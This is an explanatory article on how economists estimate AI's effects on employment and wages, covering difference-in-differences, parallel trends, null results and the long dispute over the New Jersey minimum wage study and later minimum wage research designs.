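# Measuring AI's effects on employment and wages: methods, early evidence and lessons from minimum wage research

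## How an effect on jobs or pay is estimated

Research on how artificial intelligence affects employment and wages grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts since then have ranged from mass unemployment to hardly any job losses. To test these forecasts, economists have to estimate a causal effect, meaning the change in employment or pay that happened because of AI, as distinct from the total change while AI was spreading.

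The change in employment after AI arrived can differ greatly from AI's effect on employment, because employment changes for many reasons. Central banks raise interest rates, and companies cut staff they hired during a boom. An occupation that shrank by 4 percent after 2022 might have grown without AI, or it might have shrunk by 4 percent anyway. To measure an effect, economists need the counterfactual, which is what employment or pay would have been without the change under study. Nobody can observe it, because there is only one labour market and AI is already in it, so every estimate of AI's effect on jobs relies on a substitute.

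### Comparing changes in two groups

One possible substitute is the past. An economist could compare the number of programmers today with the number in 2022, but that would charge to AI everything else that happened in between. Another is a different group of workers today, say electricians, but electricians and programmers differed in number and pay long before chatbots. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

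estimate = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. Such a design imitates an experiment when nobody assigned the treatment at random. The treatment, a term borrowed from medicine, is the change whose effect is being estimated, such as the arrival of AI or the higher minimum wage that David Card and Alan Krueger examined in their well-known New Jersey study.

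Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economist sorts occupations into a more exposed and a less exposed group and sets employment in each at 100 in 2022. By 2025, employment is 96 in the more exposed group and 104 in the less exposed group. The economist uses the less exposed group as the counterfactual, assuming that employment in the more exposed group would otherwise have grown to 104 too. The estimated effect is therefore −4 − 4 = −8, twice the observed fall in the more exposed group. Effects on pay can be calculated the same way.

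Exposure here means a rating of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Adoption means that a worker or firm actually uses AI. The two can differ. Several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, according to a 2026 research review from Brookings, a policy institute in Washington.

The −8 is an effect of AI only under the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed alike without the treatment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as an equation between two averages. If Y(0) is the employment an occupation would have had without AI, then

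average of [Y(0) after − Y(0) before] in the exposed group = the same average in the less exposed group

No data can confirm the equation directly, because its left-hand side is the counterfactual. The equation allows large permanent differences between groups. Programmers may earn twice as much as cooks, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without AI.

Whether two groups would have followed the same trend without AI depends on the unit of measurement. For example, an exposed group of 200,000 workers and a comparison group of 100,000 might each have grown by 4 percent without AI. Their trends are parallel in percentages, but the exposed group would have gained 8,000 workers and the comparison group 4,000. A researcher comparing changes in headcount would wrongly attribute the extra 4,000 jobs to AI.

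The method also assumes that nobody reacted to the treatment in advance. If employers had already slowed hiring in 2022 because they expected better software, the starting level would be too low and the estimated loss too small. A further assumption is that there is no spillover, meaning that the treatment does not affect the comparison group. Workers who lose an exposed job and take a less exposed one violate this assumption, and Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that such moves can enlarge the measured gap. Such moves could have produced the result in the invented example. If the two groups are equally large and four in every hundred workers move from the exposed group to the less exposed one, employment goes to 96 and 104 and the estimate is −8, although the total number of jobs has not changed. This estimate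 is a relative effect, meaning a gap between groups. An aggregate effect is a change in total employment or average pay across the economy, and a comparison of groups misses whatever AI does to both alike.

### When the groups were already drifting apart

Economists cannot observe the counterfactual after 2022, but they can check whether the groups had begun to diverge before the treatment. Such a divergence, known as a pre-trend, is a sign that parallel trends may fail. The table shows two possible histories for the invented example.

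| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady before 2022** | | | |
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| Gap relative to 2022 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| **Diverging before 2022** | | | |
| Exposed occupations | 104 | 100 | 96 |
| Less exposed occupations | 96 | 100 | 104 |
| Gap relative to 2022 | +8 | 0 | −8 |

Difference-in-differences from 2022 to 2025 gives an estimate of −8 points in both cases. But in the second case, the exposed group had already lost 8 points relative to the other group between 2019 and 2022, and the later loss continues the same trend. If that trend would have continued without AI, the effect of AI is zero. This problem also arises in real data. Brookings cites research in which job postings for AI-exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was public.

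The rows labelled "gap" are a small event study, which is a difference-in-differences estimated separately for each period before and after an event. Economists usually plot these estimates against time. Values near zero before the event and a break just after it are evidence of a real effect, while a steady slope through the event is evidence against one.

A flat line before the event is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups could still diverge afterwards for other reasons. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Bar mitzvahs take place at about that age, but they do not cause the divergence. Noisy data can also hide a real drift. In a simple case with no true effect, a steady drift that the usual test would detect only half the time will also produce a spurious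 "significant" effect half the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent. Simulations based on papers from three leading economics journals suggest that drifts of this size often cause a bias as large as the effect the papers report.

For this reason, Roth and colleagues describe methods that show how badly parallel trends would have to fail to overturn the conclusion. In the example, suppose the largest divergence in any earlier three-year period was 3 points. If the hidden divergence after 2022 was no larger, the true effect lies between −11 and −5, before allowing for sampling error. For the true effect to be zero, the later divergence would have to be about 2.7 times the largest earlier one. Readers can then judge whether a divergence that large is plausible.

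### Fixed effects and the causes they leave in

In practice economists rarely subtract four averages by hand. They run a regression, which for two groups and two periods gives the identical answer:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Y is employment in occupation i at time t, D is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, Post is 1 after the treatment begins, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate. The terms α and φ are fixed effects, which control for whatever is constant within a unit, such as a firm or an occupation, or common to all units in a period. Here α removes the permanent difference between programmers and cooks, and φ removes the effect of a recession that hits all occupations equally.

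If a recession hits programmers harder than other workers, a researcher can mistake its effect for that of AI. Such a recession is a confounder, meaning another cause that moves together with the treatment. Occupations exposed to AI have several other possible confounders. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) also gives remote work as an example. Remote work overlaps with AI exposure because the work a chatbot can do is mostly done at a computer, and people can do much of that from home. Researchers can control for confounders, but only for the ones they have thought of and can measure.

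States raise their minimum wages in different years, and firms adopt AI in different months. When treatment dates differ like this, the standard regression partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. If the effect on the early adopters is still growing, this biases the estimate, which in extreme cases is positive even though every effect is negative. Econometricians have developed estimators that avoid these comparisons. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with the standard regression and two newer estimators. The sign changed in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons, but only 2.8 to 3.9 percent had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. This is reassuring about the standard regression, but the newer estimators still depend on parallel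 trends, as it does.

### Why theory does not settle the sign

These methods are needed because a technology that saves labour can either reduce or increase employment. Each unit of output takes less labour, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out a simple case. Labour is the only input, so output is A × L, where L is the number of workers and A is output per worker. Competition keeps the price equal to cost, so with a fixed wage w the price is w/A. Customers buy a quantity D that depends on the price, and the industry therefore needs L = D/A workers. Now let output per worker rise by a small percentage g. The price falls by about g. Sales rise by about e × g, where e is the elasticity of demand for the product, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Subtract the labour saved on each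 unit, and

change in employment ≈ (e − 1) × g

The same 10 percent productivity gain in the same kind of firm can reduce employment in one market and increase it in another, depending on e. With e = 0.5, sales rise by about 5 percent while each worker produces 10 percent more, so employment falls by about 5 percent. With e = 2, sales rise by about 20 percent and employment grows by about 10 percent.

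Employment can grow and later shrink within a single industry as productivity rises. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. Later the market became saturated, and demand responded less to price. By Bessen's admittedly rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Employment of production workers in the broader woven-textile industry fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

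The dividing line at e = 1 comes from this model's assumption that technology makes workers more productive and never replaces them. If AI can do every task in a job, demand for the product no longer protects the worker. Imas and a co-author argue in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that jobs with few distinct tasks are the most vulnerable to this. Complete replacement has been rare. Bessen finds that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

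*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops the assumption in a simulation that lets firms hire AI workers alongside people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula implies more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 the rise was 0.7 points, and at 8 it was too small to distinguish from zero. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show that the threshold can be well above 1. Of the 21.6 jobs lost at an elasticity of 1.5, 13.0 were hires that firms never made and 8.6 were layoffs. Displacement, the loss of work for people because AI does tasks they did, includes both, so researchers who counted only layoffs would have missed more than half of it.

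So whether AI raises or lowers employment or wages depends on quantities that researchers have to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the direction open, since gains from AI can raise employment or wages if demand expands enough and can lower them if it does not.

### What an estimate near zero rules out

Many studies of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) report a null result, meaning an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The usefulness of a null result depends on its confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, conventionally at the 95 percent level.

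Suppose two studies both estimate an employment effect of zero, one with an interval from −1 to +1 percent and the other with an interval from −12 to +12 percent. The narrower interval excludes both the 5 percent loss and the 10 percent gain from the worked example above, which is a substantial finding. The wider one includes both, so someone who expected either outcome has no reason to reconsider.

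Abadie shows in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* that a null result can be more informative than a significant one. Readers should expect significance in large datasets and on questions where an effect of exactly zero was never likely, so a null result changes their beliefs more. Abadie recommends reporting confidence intervals rather than just labelling results "significant" or "not significant".

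Research on AI has produced both precise and imprecise null results. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official labour records and could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent two years on. The American evidence that Meng and Chen examined is much less precise. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had cut employment in proportion to the hours saved, the loss would have been larger in heavily exposed occupations but only around 2 percent on average, and an average effect that small is hard to detect in a household survey.

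Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons of exposed and less exposed occupations from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. They checked whether the intervals around the estimates excluded the worst case, in which all the time saved by AI becomes lost jobs. Neither interval did. One included employment responses of up to 0.39 per unit of AI time, compared with 0.36 in the worst case, and the other included responses of up to 0.45, compared with 0.35. The exact margins deserve little weight because the calculation assumes, among other things, that all occupations respond alike to a given amount of AI use. But a finding of "no clear effect" here is compatible with both no job losses and the largest losses that the reported time savings could produce.

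Very large samples create the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues (2026) analysed the first jobs of 1,258,068 graduates. Adding measures of how far AI overlapped with what the graduates had studied raised the share of variation that the model explained by just 0.0001 for starting salary and 0.0002 for time spent searching for a job. They write that significance doesn't distinguish between findings in a sample this large, so they judge their estimates by size.

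## The minimum wage prediction and its first test in New Jersey

Economists disagreed about how to estimate a counterfactual long before generative AI, and longest of all in research on the minimum wage. Standard theory predicts that employers will employ fewer people if a minimum wage is binding, meaning that it is higher than the wage they would otherwise pay. According to Dube and Lindner's *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (2024), economists were highly sceptical about the benefits of minimum wages for much of the twentieth century. FEE, a free-market foundation, says there was a broad consensus by the early 1990s that a higher minimum reduces employment. Some economists dissented, including Richard Lester, who surveyed executives in the 1940s about what determined how many people they employed. The executives ranked demand for their products first and rated wages as much less important.

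### Why a wage floor should cost jobs

In the competitive model, many employers compete for identical workers. Each takes the going wage as given and hires until one more worker would cost more than that worker brings in. A higher minimum wage makes some jobs unprofitable. Brown, Gilroy and Kohen (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Minimum Wage on Employment and Unemployment* that the percentage loss of employment equals the percentage rise in the wage times the elasticity of demand for labour. Employers need not dismiss anyone to cut jobs. In a survey from the period, about 13 percent of minimum wage workers left or lost their jobs each month, so an employer could shrink its workforce quickly by not replacing them.

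Dube and Lindner give the formula for a firm that uses labour and capital:

percentage change in employment ÷ percentage change in wage = −(1 − s) × σ − s × η

Here s is labour's share of production, σ is how easily the firm can replace labour with capital, and η is the elasticity of demand for its product. The first term is the substitution effect, which occurs because workers have become more expensive relative to machines. The second is the scale effect, which occurs because the firm raises its prices to cover the higher wage and sells less. With invented values of s = 0.3, σ = 0.5 and η = 1, the sum is −0.35 − 0.3 = −0.65, so a 10 percent higher wage reduces employment by about 6.5 percent. Labour-saving technology can raise or lower employment, but both terms here are negative, so the model predicts that a higher wage reduces it. This prediction assumes that employers have no power over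 wages, that firms can enter and leave the market freely, and that workers have no preference between workplaces.

### The evidence before 1994

Most of the evidence for the prediction came from time-series studies, which follow the same quantities over many years. Brown, Gilroy and Kohen reviewed about 25 of them. The studies concentrated on American teenagers because about half of them earned the minimum. A typical study related the share of teenagers in work each quarter to the federal minimum wage, measured relative to average pay and adjusted for how many workers the law covered. It also controlled for the business cycle. The studies estimated that a 10 percent increase in the minimum reduced teenage employment by about 1 to 3 percent, and none found a gain for teenagers as a whole. An update, *Time-Series Evidence of the Effect of the Minimum Wage on Youth Employment* (Brown, Gilroy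 and Kohen, 1983), put the loss at about 1 percent.

This agreement was weaker evidence than it appears. All the studies drew on the Current Population Survey, and the later ones mostly added years to the data of the earlier ones, so they were closer to repetitions than to independent tests. Few reported how the estimate changed with different controls. The federal minimum also applied across the whole country, so the studies had no untreated group and instead compared teenage employment with its level in other years, adjusting for the state of the economy.

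In a 1995 review quoted by Econlib, John Kennan compared detecting the minimum wage's effect on employment to finding a needle in a haystack. If the conventional estimates were right, the median increase in the federal minimum, 12 percent, would change the teenage employment rate by about one percentage point, and the rate often moves that much from one month to the next.

### Two states, before and after

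New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on 1 April 1992, an increase its legislature had scheduled in 1990. The minimum in neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25, so that state could serve as a comparison group. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the change. They chose fast food because the industry employs many low-wage workers, complies with the law and has no tips, which would make pay harder to measure.

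In February and March 1992, Card and Krueger surveyed 410 Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers restaurants by telephone, 331 of them in New Jersey and 79 in eastern Pennsylvania. They called the same restaurants again in November and December. An interviewer drove to the 39 that did not respond by telephone and found that six had closed permanently. Card and Krueger counted employment at those six as zero, because leaving them out would have hidden any job losses at restaurants that the higher wage put out of business.

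They measured employment in full-time equivalents, counting each part-time worker as half a full-time one. The average starting wage rose from $4.61 to $5.08 in New Jersey and hardly changed in Pennsylvania, so the law clearly raised pay. Employment changed as follows.

| Full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant | New Jersey | Pennsylvania | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 20.44 | 23.33 | −2.89 |
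| After the increase | 21.03 | 21.17 | −0.14 |
| Change | +0.59 | −2.16 | +2.76 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is +2.76 workers per restaurant, or about 13 percent. (Subtracting the rounded changes gives 2.75.) Its standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, is 1.36, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 5.4. Card and Krueger calculated from the older time-series estimates that the minimum wage increase should have reduced employment by 0.4 to 1.0 workers per restaurant, a range that lies entirely outside the confidence interval.

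Their estimate was less decisive when they used the percentage change at each restaurant instead of the change in the number of workers. The relative gain was then 5 percent with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +15 percent, which includes nearly all of the predicted losses. The two measures differ because the gains were concentrated in larger restaurants.

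A second comparison used only New Jersey restaurants. Those that already paid $5.00 or more had little reason to react to the law, so they could serve as the comparison group. They lost an average of 2.04 workers, almost as many as the Pennsylvania restaurants, while those that had paid exactly $4.25 gained 1.32. The difference of 3.36 workers has a standard error of 1.48. Since both groups were in New Jersey, a slump confined to Pennsylvania cannot explain it.

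Card and Krueger also ran a placebo test in Pennsylvania. They calculated how much each restaurant there would have had to raise pay to reach $5.05, although no law required it, and checked whether this amount predicted employment growth. It did not, but the standard error was 22.0, larger than the full-sample coefficient of 14.9, so the test could easily have missed a relationship as strong as the one they attributed to the law.

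### Early objections to the design

The estimate is positive mainly because employment fell in Pennsylvania. Kennan wrote that the result resembled a trial in which "the drug has no effect but the placebo makes people sick", and would have found a rise in New Jersey with no change in Pennsylvania more persuasive. Either pattern can give the same estimate, but the observed one requires the reader to believe that New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost about two workers each if the minimum had stayed at $4.25.

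There are reasons to believe that without the minimum wage increase, fast-food employment in New Jersey would have fallen as it did in Pennsylvania. The regional economy was weakening in 1992, unemployment rose more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, and New Jersey's better-paying restaurants shrank. But Card and Krueger had only one survey from before the increase, so they could not check whether employment in the two states had been following the same trend beforehand.

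Card later acknowledged in an interview with Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, that such natural experiments have another weakness because they may include only two states. The standard error of 1.36 reflects differences among restaurants. If something else had affected all of Pennsylvania's restaurants in 1992, it would have confounded the comparison, and interviewing more restaurants would not have solved the problem. The comparison within New Jersey reduces this concern, though low-wage and high-wage restaurants there may also have faced different conditions.

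New Jersey's employers had two years' notice of the increase, so some may have cut jobs before the first survey. Brown and colleagues considered this plausible for scheduled increases. But employers could not be sure of the new rate. In March 1992 the legislature voted to phase in the increase over two years, by a margin just short of what it needed to override a veto. The full increase went ahead only because the governor vetoed the change.

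The survey also covered only restaurants that existed before the increase, so it could not show whether the increase kept new ones from opening. As a partial check, Card and Krueger compared growth in the number of McDonald's outlets across states between 1986 and 1991. They found no sign that higher minimum wages slowed this growth, but described the evidence as limited.

Kennan also noted that economists had made comparisons of this kind much earlier. In 1915 Marie Obenauer and Bertha von der Nienburg published a study of stores in Portland, Oregon, after a minimum wage for women took effect. Women lost more jobs than men, but they attributed little, if any, of women's overall loss to the law. The stores' sales had fallen by 8.6 percent in a recession, and men's jobs were less vulnerable to it. Their interviews did show that stores had replaced experienced women in the least skilled positions,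 who were entitled to $9.25 a week, with girls and apprentices whom they could pay $6. A count of workers per restaurant, like the one in New Jersey, would not show this kind of substitution.

### Payroll records with the opposite sign

The restaurant industry soon produced different data. Richard Berman, a lobbyist for restaurant companies, also headed the Employment Policies Institute, an employers' group that opposed the minimum wage. In 1995 he announced that payroll records from 71 fast-food restaurants in the two states contradicted the telephone survey, which he called "grossly inaccurate", according to The American Prospect's *cooked order* (2001). He cited an analysis of the records by the economists David Neumark of Michigan State University and William Wascher of the Federal Reserve. The Economic Policy Institute (1996), a think tank on the other side of the debate, objected that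 the results were statistically imprecise and that other researchers did not yet have access to the records.

Neumark and Wascher then collected more payroll records, which brought the total to 230 restaurants from the same four chains. Using these data, *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* estimated that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania. The estimate was statistically significant and implied that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduces employment by about 2.4 percent, well within the range of the older time-series studies. For comparable sets of restaurants, the telephone data implied a gain of 17.6 percent.

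Neumark and Wascher questioned the quality of the telephone data. The standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the full telephone sample as in the payroll records. The interviewer accidentally called 11 restaurants twice, and the differences between their answers suggest that about 30 percent of the variation in reported employment was noise. But random errors make a difference-in-differences estimate less precise without biasing it up or down, as long as managers in both states make the same kinds of errors. Noise could therefore have made the telephone estimate much too high or much too low, but it gave no particular reason to expect a false gain.

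### The re-test on government records

Card and Krueger (2000) replied using confidential records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the employment figures that employers report each quarter for unemployment insurance taxes. They followed 687 restaurants that neither side of the dispute had selected. The restaurants belonged to the largest chains and were in New Jersey and 14 Pennsylvania counties, including the 7 counties in the original survey.

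Between February–March and November–December 1992, average employment per establishment rose by 0.41 workers in New Jersey but fell by 0.12 in the original Pennsylvania counties and by 0.53 in the wider group. New Jersey's relative gain was therefore about 0.5 or 0.9 workers, depending on the comparison group. The gain was small and statistically insignificant in most of the re-test's regressions. February to November most closely matches the period of the original study's telephone survey. Over those months, counting part-time and full-time workers equally, the relative gain was 1.1 workers in the government records, less than half the 2.4 in the survey.

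Card and Krueger then examined why the payroll sample showed a loss. Like their own survey, it showed that employment within New Jersey grew faster in areas where the law had raised wages more. The two datasets differed on Pennsylvania, where the payroll sample showed rising employment. Berman's original Pennsylvania records all came from a single Burger King franchisee. The payroll data also measured hours rather than the number of workers, and some restaurants reported them weekly, others every two weeks or monthly. Restaurants reporting every two weeks showed faster growth, possibly because of Thanksgiving and a severe storm in December 1992, and they made up a larger share of the Pennsylvania sample. After Card and Krueger adjusted for the reporting interval, growth in the two states was nearly identical.

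The government records contain no information on hours, so they would show no change if an employer responded to the higher wage by shortening shifts. Only the payroll sample measured hours directly, and its result depended on the comparison group and on the adjustment for reporting periods.

The states' roles were reversed in 1996, when a federal increase raised the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, where the state minimum was already higher. *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998) found no relative job losses in Pennsylvania. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier result to some peculiarity of Pennsylvania in 1992, although both tests compare the same two states.

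In 1994 Card and Krueger concluded that the New Jersey law increased employment, but by 2000 they concluded that it had "little or no systematic effect" on total fast-food employment in the state. The large losses that some people had predicted had not appeared either. Neumark and Wascher were not persuaded. In a later review they found few, if any, convincing studies with positive effects, and strong evidence of losses among the least skilled workers. Later research designs have narrowed this disagreement without ending it.

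### When employers have power over wages

If a higher minimum wage does not reduce employment, at least one assumption of the competitive model must be wrong. The most likely one is the assumption that employers have no control over wages. Monopsony strictly means a labour market with a single employer, but economists also use the term for any employer that has to pay more to attract more workers.

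Suppose a restaurant employs ten people at $10 an hour and can attract an eleventh only by paying $11. The owner cannot easily pay a newcomer more than everyone else, so all eleven would get $11. Payroll would rise by $21 an hour, from $100 to $121. If the eleventh worker brought in $15 an hour, the owner would not hire them.

Now a law sets a minimum wage of $11. The ten existing workers must be paid $11 whether or not the owner hires anyone else, so payroll is already $110. Hiring the eleventh worker raises it to $121, an extra $11 for someone who brings in $15, so the owner hires, and employment and the wage both rise. The owner is worse off than before the law, because payroll has grown by $21 and revenue by only $15, which is why the owner did not raise pay voluntarily. A minimum wage of $16 would make the eleventh worker unprofitable again, along with any of the first ten who bring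 in less than $16. Under monopsony, a moderate minimum wage can therefore increase employment, while a high one reduces it.

Economists had known this argument since at least the 1940s, but most thought it had little practical importance, because few low-wage workers live where only one employer is hiring. In 1982 Brown, Gilroy and Kohen saw little evidence that monopsony mattered in modern low-wage labour markets. From the 1980s, theorists showed that employers can have power over wages even in markets with many employers. Workers need time to find another job, and they care about things other than pay, such as the journey to work, so an employer who pays slightly less than its rivals does not lose all its workers.

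One of these search models predicts that a minimum wage will increase employment most at the firms that paid least, as Card and Krueger found within New Jersey. But their price data do not fit the model. A monopsonist that hires more workers produces more, so prices should fall. Before sales tax, the price of a full meal rose about 4 percent more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, while the competitive model implied roughly 2.2 percent. Within New Jersey, prices rose no faster at the restaurants whose wage costs had risen most, which neither model predicts in its simple form. Card and Krueger also looked at restaurants that had been paying staff bonuses for finding recruits, a possible sign of a worker shortage. Under monopsony, these restaurants should have gained the most workers, but their employment grew no faster than at other restaurants.

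In 1994, therefore, monopsony could explain the employment result but not the rest of the evidence. Later research has given it more support. For example, *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023) studied 47 large US counties where the minimum wage reached $15 or more by early 2022, and found that higher minimums made restaurant workers less likely to leave their jobs.

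## Why minimum wage estimates still conflict, and what carries over to AI

The New Jersey studies reported their results in workers per restaurant or as a percentage of employment. These figures are hard to compare across laws because the same minimum wage increase might raise the average teenager's pay noticeably but barely change the average 40-year-old's. Economists therefore often report the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the affected workers' wages.

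Dube and Lindner give an example in which a 10 percent higher minimum wage reduces a group's employment by 1 percent. If the group's average wage rose by 1 percent, the own-wage elasticity is −1, and the group's total pay is roughly unchanged. If the average wage rose by 10 percent, the elasticity is −0.1, and the job loss is small relative to the wage gain. Including workers the law does not affect leaves the elasticity unchanged, because it dilutes the changes in employment and wages equally.

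Starting pay in New Jersey's restaurants rose by about 10 percent, so Card and Krueger's telephone survey implies an own-wage elasticity of roughly +1.3, while Neumark and Wascher's payroll records imply roughly −0.45.

Publication bias would distort an average of the elasticities from every study. This bias arises when journals accept, or researchers submit, significant results more readily than null results. Suppose the true effect is a 1 percent loss of employment and every study has a standard error of 1 percentage point. An estimated loss is then significant only if it is about 2 percent or more. If journals publish only those estimates, the published losses will average about 2.5 percent, even if every researcher is honest. According to Dube and Lindner, Card and Krueger documented serious publication bias in the older time-series studies. Neumark (2022) acknowledged in *What Can We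 Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment?* that economists also disagree about what the later literature shows as a whole.

### From state panels to border counties

From 1992, when Neumark and Wascher published an early example, economists pooled many states and years in a single regression, which reduced the risk of relying on only two states. These state panels relate employment, usually of teenagers or restaurant workers, to the logarithm of each state's minimum wage, with fixed effects for states and years.

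The results of Neumark and Wascher's 1992 study depended heavily on the controls. Teenage employment was higher where the minimum wage was higher, but the relationship reversed once they controlled for the share of teenagers in school. Dube and Lindner suspect that this control removes part of the minimum wage's effect, because a minimum wage may itself change how many teenagers stay in school.

They attribute much of the problem to the comparison group. Between 1980 and 2019, 35 states raised their own minimum wage and 15 never did. Restaurant employment in the 35 states fell well behind that in the other 15 between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, although the relative minimum wages of the two groups were almost identical in 1980 and 1995. State fixed effects do not remove this drift because they compare each state with its own average over the whole period. The regression can therefore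 attribute a decline from the 1980s to a law passed decades later.

Dube and Lindner showed that the estimated effect of the minimum wage increases that began around 2014 depends on which years are used as the "before" period. When they used 2010–2013, the own-wage elasticity for restaurants was +0.13, with a standard error of 0.27. When they added most of the years back to 1980, it was −0.76, with a standard error of 0.36.

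Dube, Lester and Reich tried to solve the problem in 2010 by comparing all pairs of adjacent counties on opposite sides of a state border. They gave each pair its own time effects, so that each county was compared only with the one across the border. A regional recession would affect both. They found that higher minimum wages clearly raised restaurant workers' pay but had little effect on restaurant employment.

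Neighbouring counties have drawbacks as a comparison group. One is spillover, since workers may cross the border to take better-paid jobs. Border counties in the western United States are also sparsely populated, so results from them may not apply to cities. In *What's Across the Border?*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2022) replaced the county pairs with commuting zones that span state lines, which they consider better approximations of local economies, and overturned the 2010 result. Dube and Lindner attribute this reversal to the same diverging trends in the 1990s. In *Reply to "Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies"*, Neumark and Wascher (2017) had earlier argued that nearby comparison groups do not change the findings much.

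### Stacking 138 increases

Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer published the most influential of the newer designs in 2019. They studied 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016 and built a separate dataset for each. Each dataset covers the state that raised its minimum and, on average, about 28 states that did not, from three years before the increase to five years after it. They stacked the 138 datasets and estimated one average effect. Because each increase has its own comparison group and time window, early adopters never serve as the comparison for late ones, and employment in the 1980s cannot become the baseline for a 2010s increase.

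Cengiz and colleagues also looked at all low-wage jobs, not only those held by teenagers or in restaurants. When a state raises its minimum to $12, jobs paying $11 disappear from the wage distribution. If employers keep the workers and raise their pay, an equal number of jobs appears at $12 or slightly above. Cengiz and colleagues counted the jobs lost within $4 below each new minimum and the jobs gained within $5 above it. The losses and gains were each about 1.7 percent of total employment, so they nearly cancelled out.

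The elasticity of employment with respect to the minimum wage was 0.001, with a standard error of 0.022, and the own-wage elasticity was 0.018, with a standard error of 0.056. The 95 percent confidence interval for the own-wage elasticity runs from about −0.09 to +0.13. If the assumptions hold, this null result is informative because it rules out all but small job losses. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* notes that the study's main regression, for which the stacked design was a check, gave an own-wage elasticity of +0.41. In their review, Dube and Lindner applied a closely related design to 60 state increases and estimated −0.03 for restaurants, with a standard error of 0.15.

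### The same design with different choices

In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) accept the event-study design for the sake of argument. They use the same data and the same 138 minimum wage increases, which averaged about 10 percent, but make different choices about the outcome, the range of wages, the events and the weights. They conclude that minimum wages reduce employment.

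Cengiz and colleagues measured jobs per resident, which can rise even when jobs are lost if the population falls faster. For example, a state with 1,000 residents and 600 jobs has an employment rate of 60 percent. If employment falls by 2 percent and the population by 3 percent, 588 jobs remain for 970 residents. The employment rate rises to 60.6 percent, although the state has lost 12 jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez avoid this problem by dividing employment by a fixed population or by using the logarithm of employment. The table gives their estimates for jobs at all wage levels, with standard errors in brackets.

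| Percentage change in total employment | States weighted by population | States weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per current resident | −0.13 (0.39) | +0.11 (0.31) |
| Jobs relative to a fixed population | −0.61 (0.28) | −1.32 (0.38) |
| Logarithm of employment | −0.52 (0.27) | −1.38 (0.35) |

The denominator matters most when states are weighted equally, because population then falls by about 0.8 percent after a minimum wage increase. When larger states get more weight, as in the original study, the change in population is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even with a fixed population, the weighted estimate for jobs within the original wage range is statistically insignificant, so changing the denominator alone does not overturn the published result.

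The significant weighted loss appears when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez include jobs outside that range. With equal weights and a fixed population, nearly two-thirds of the total loss is in jobs paying at least $5 more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that a higher minimum can close a business, so its better-paid employees lose their jobs too. Dube and Lindner consider a large effect on well-paid jobs so unlikely that they treat it as a sign of a confounder. Data on business closures in the same states could help decide between the two explanations, since the first requires enough closures to account for the lost jobs.

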